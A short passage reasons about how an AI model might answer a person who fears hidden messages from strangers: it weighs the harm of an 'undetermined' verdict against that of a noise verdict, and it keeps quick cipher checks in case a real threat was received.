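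An "undetermined" verdict can harm someone who already believes that strangers are sending them hidden messages. They may take "I can't rule it out" as a reason to keep searching, and lose sleep and work as a result. Confirming a message that isn't there could be much worse. The low base rate of real messages and the harm from further searching both favour a noise verdict. The model still has to do the quick checks first, since a frightened person may really have received a threat in a simple cipher.
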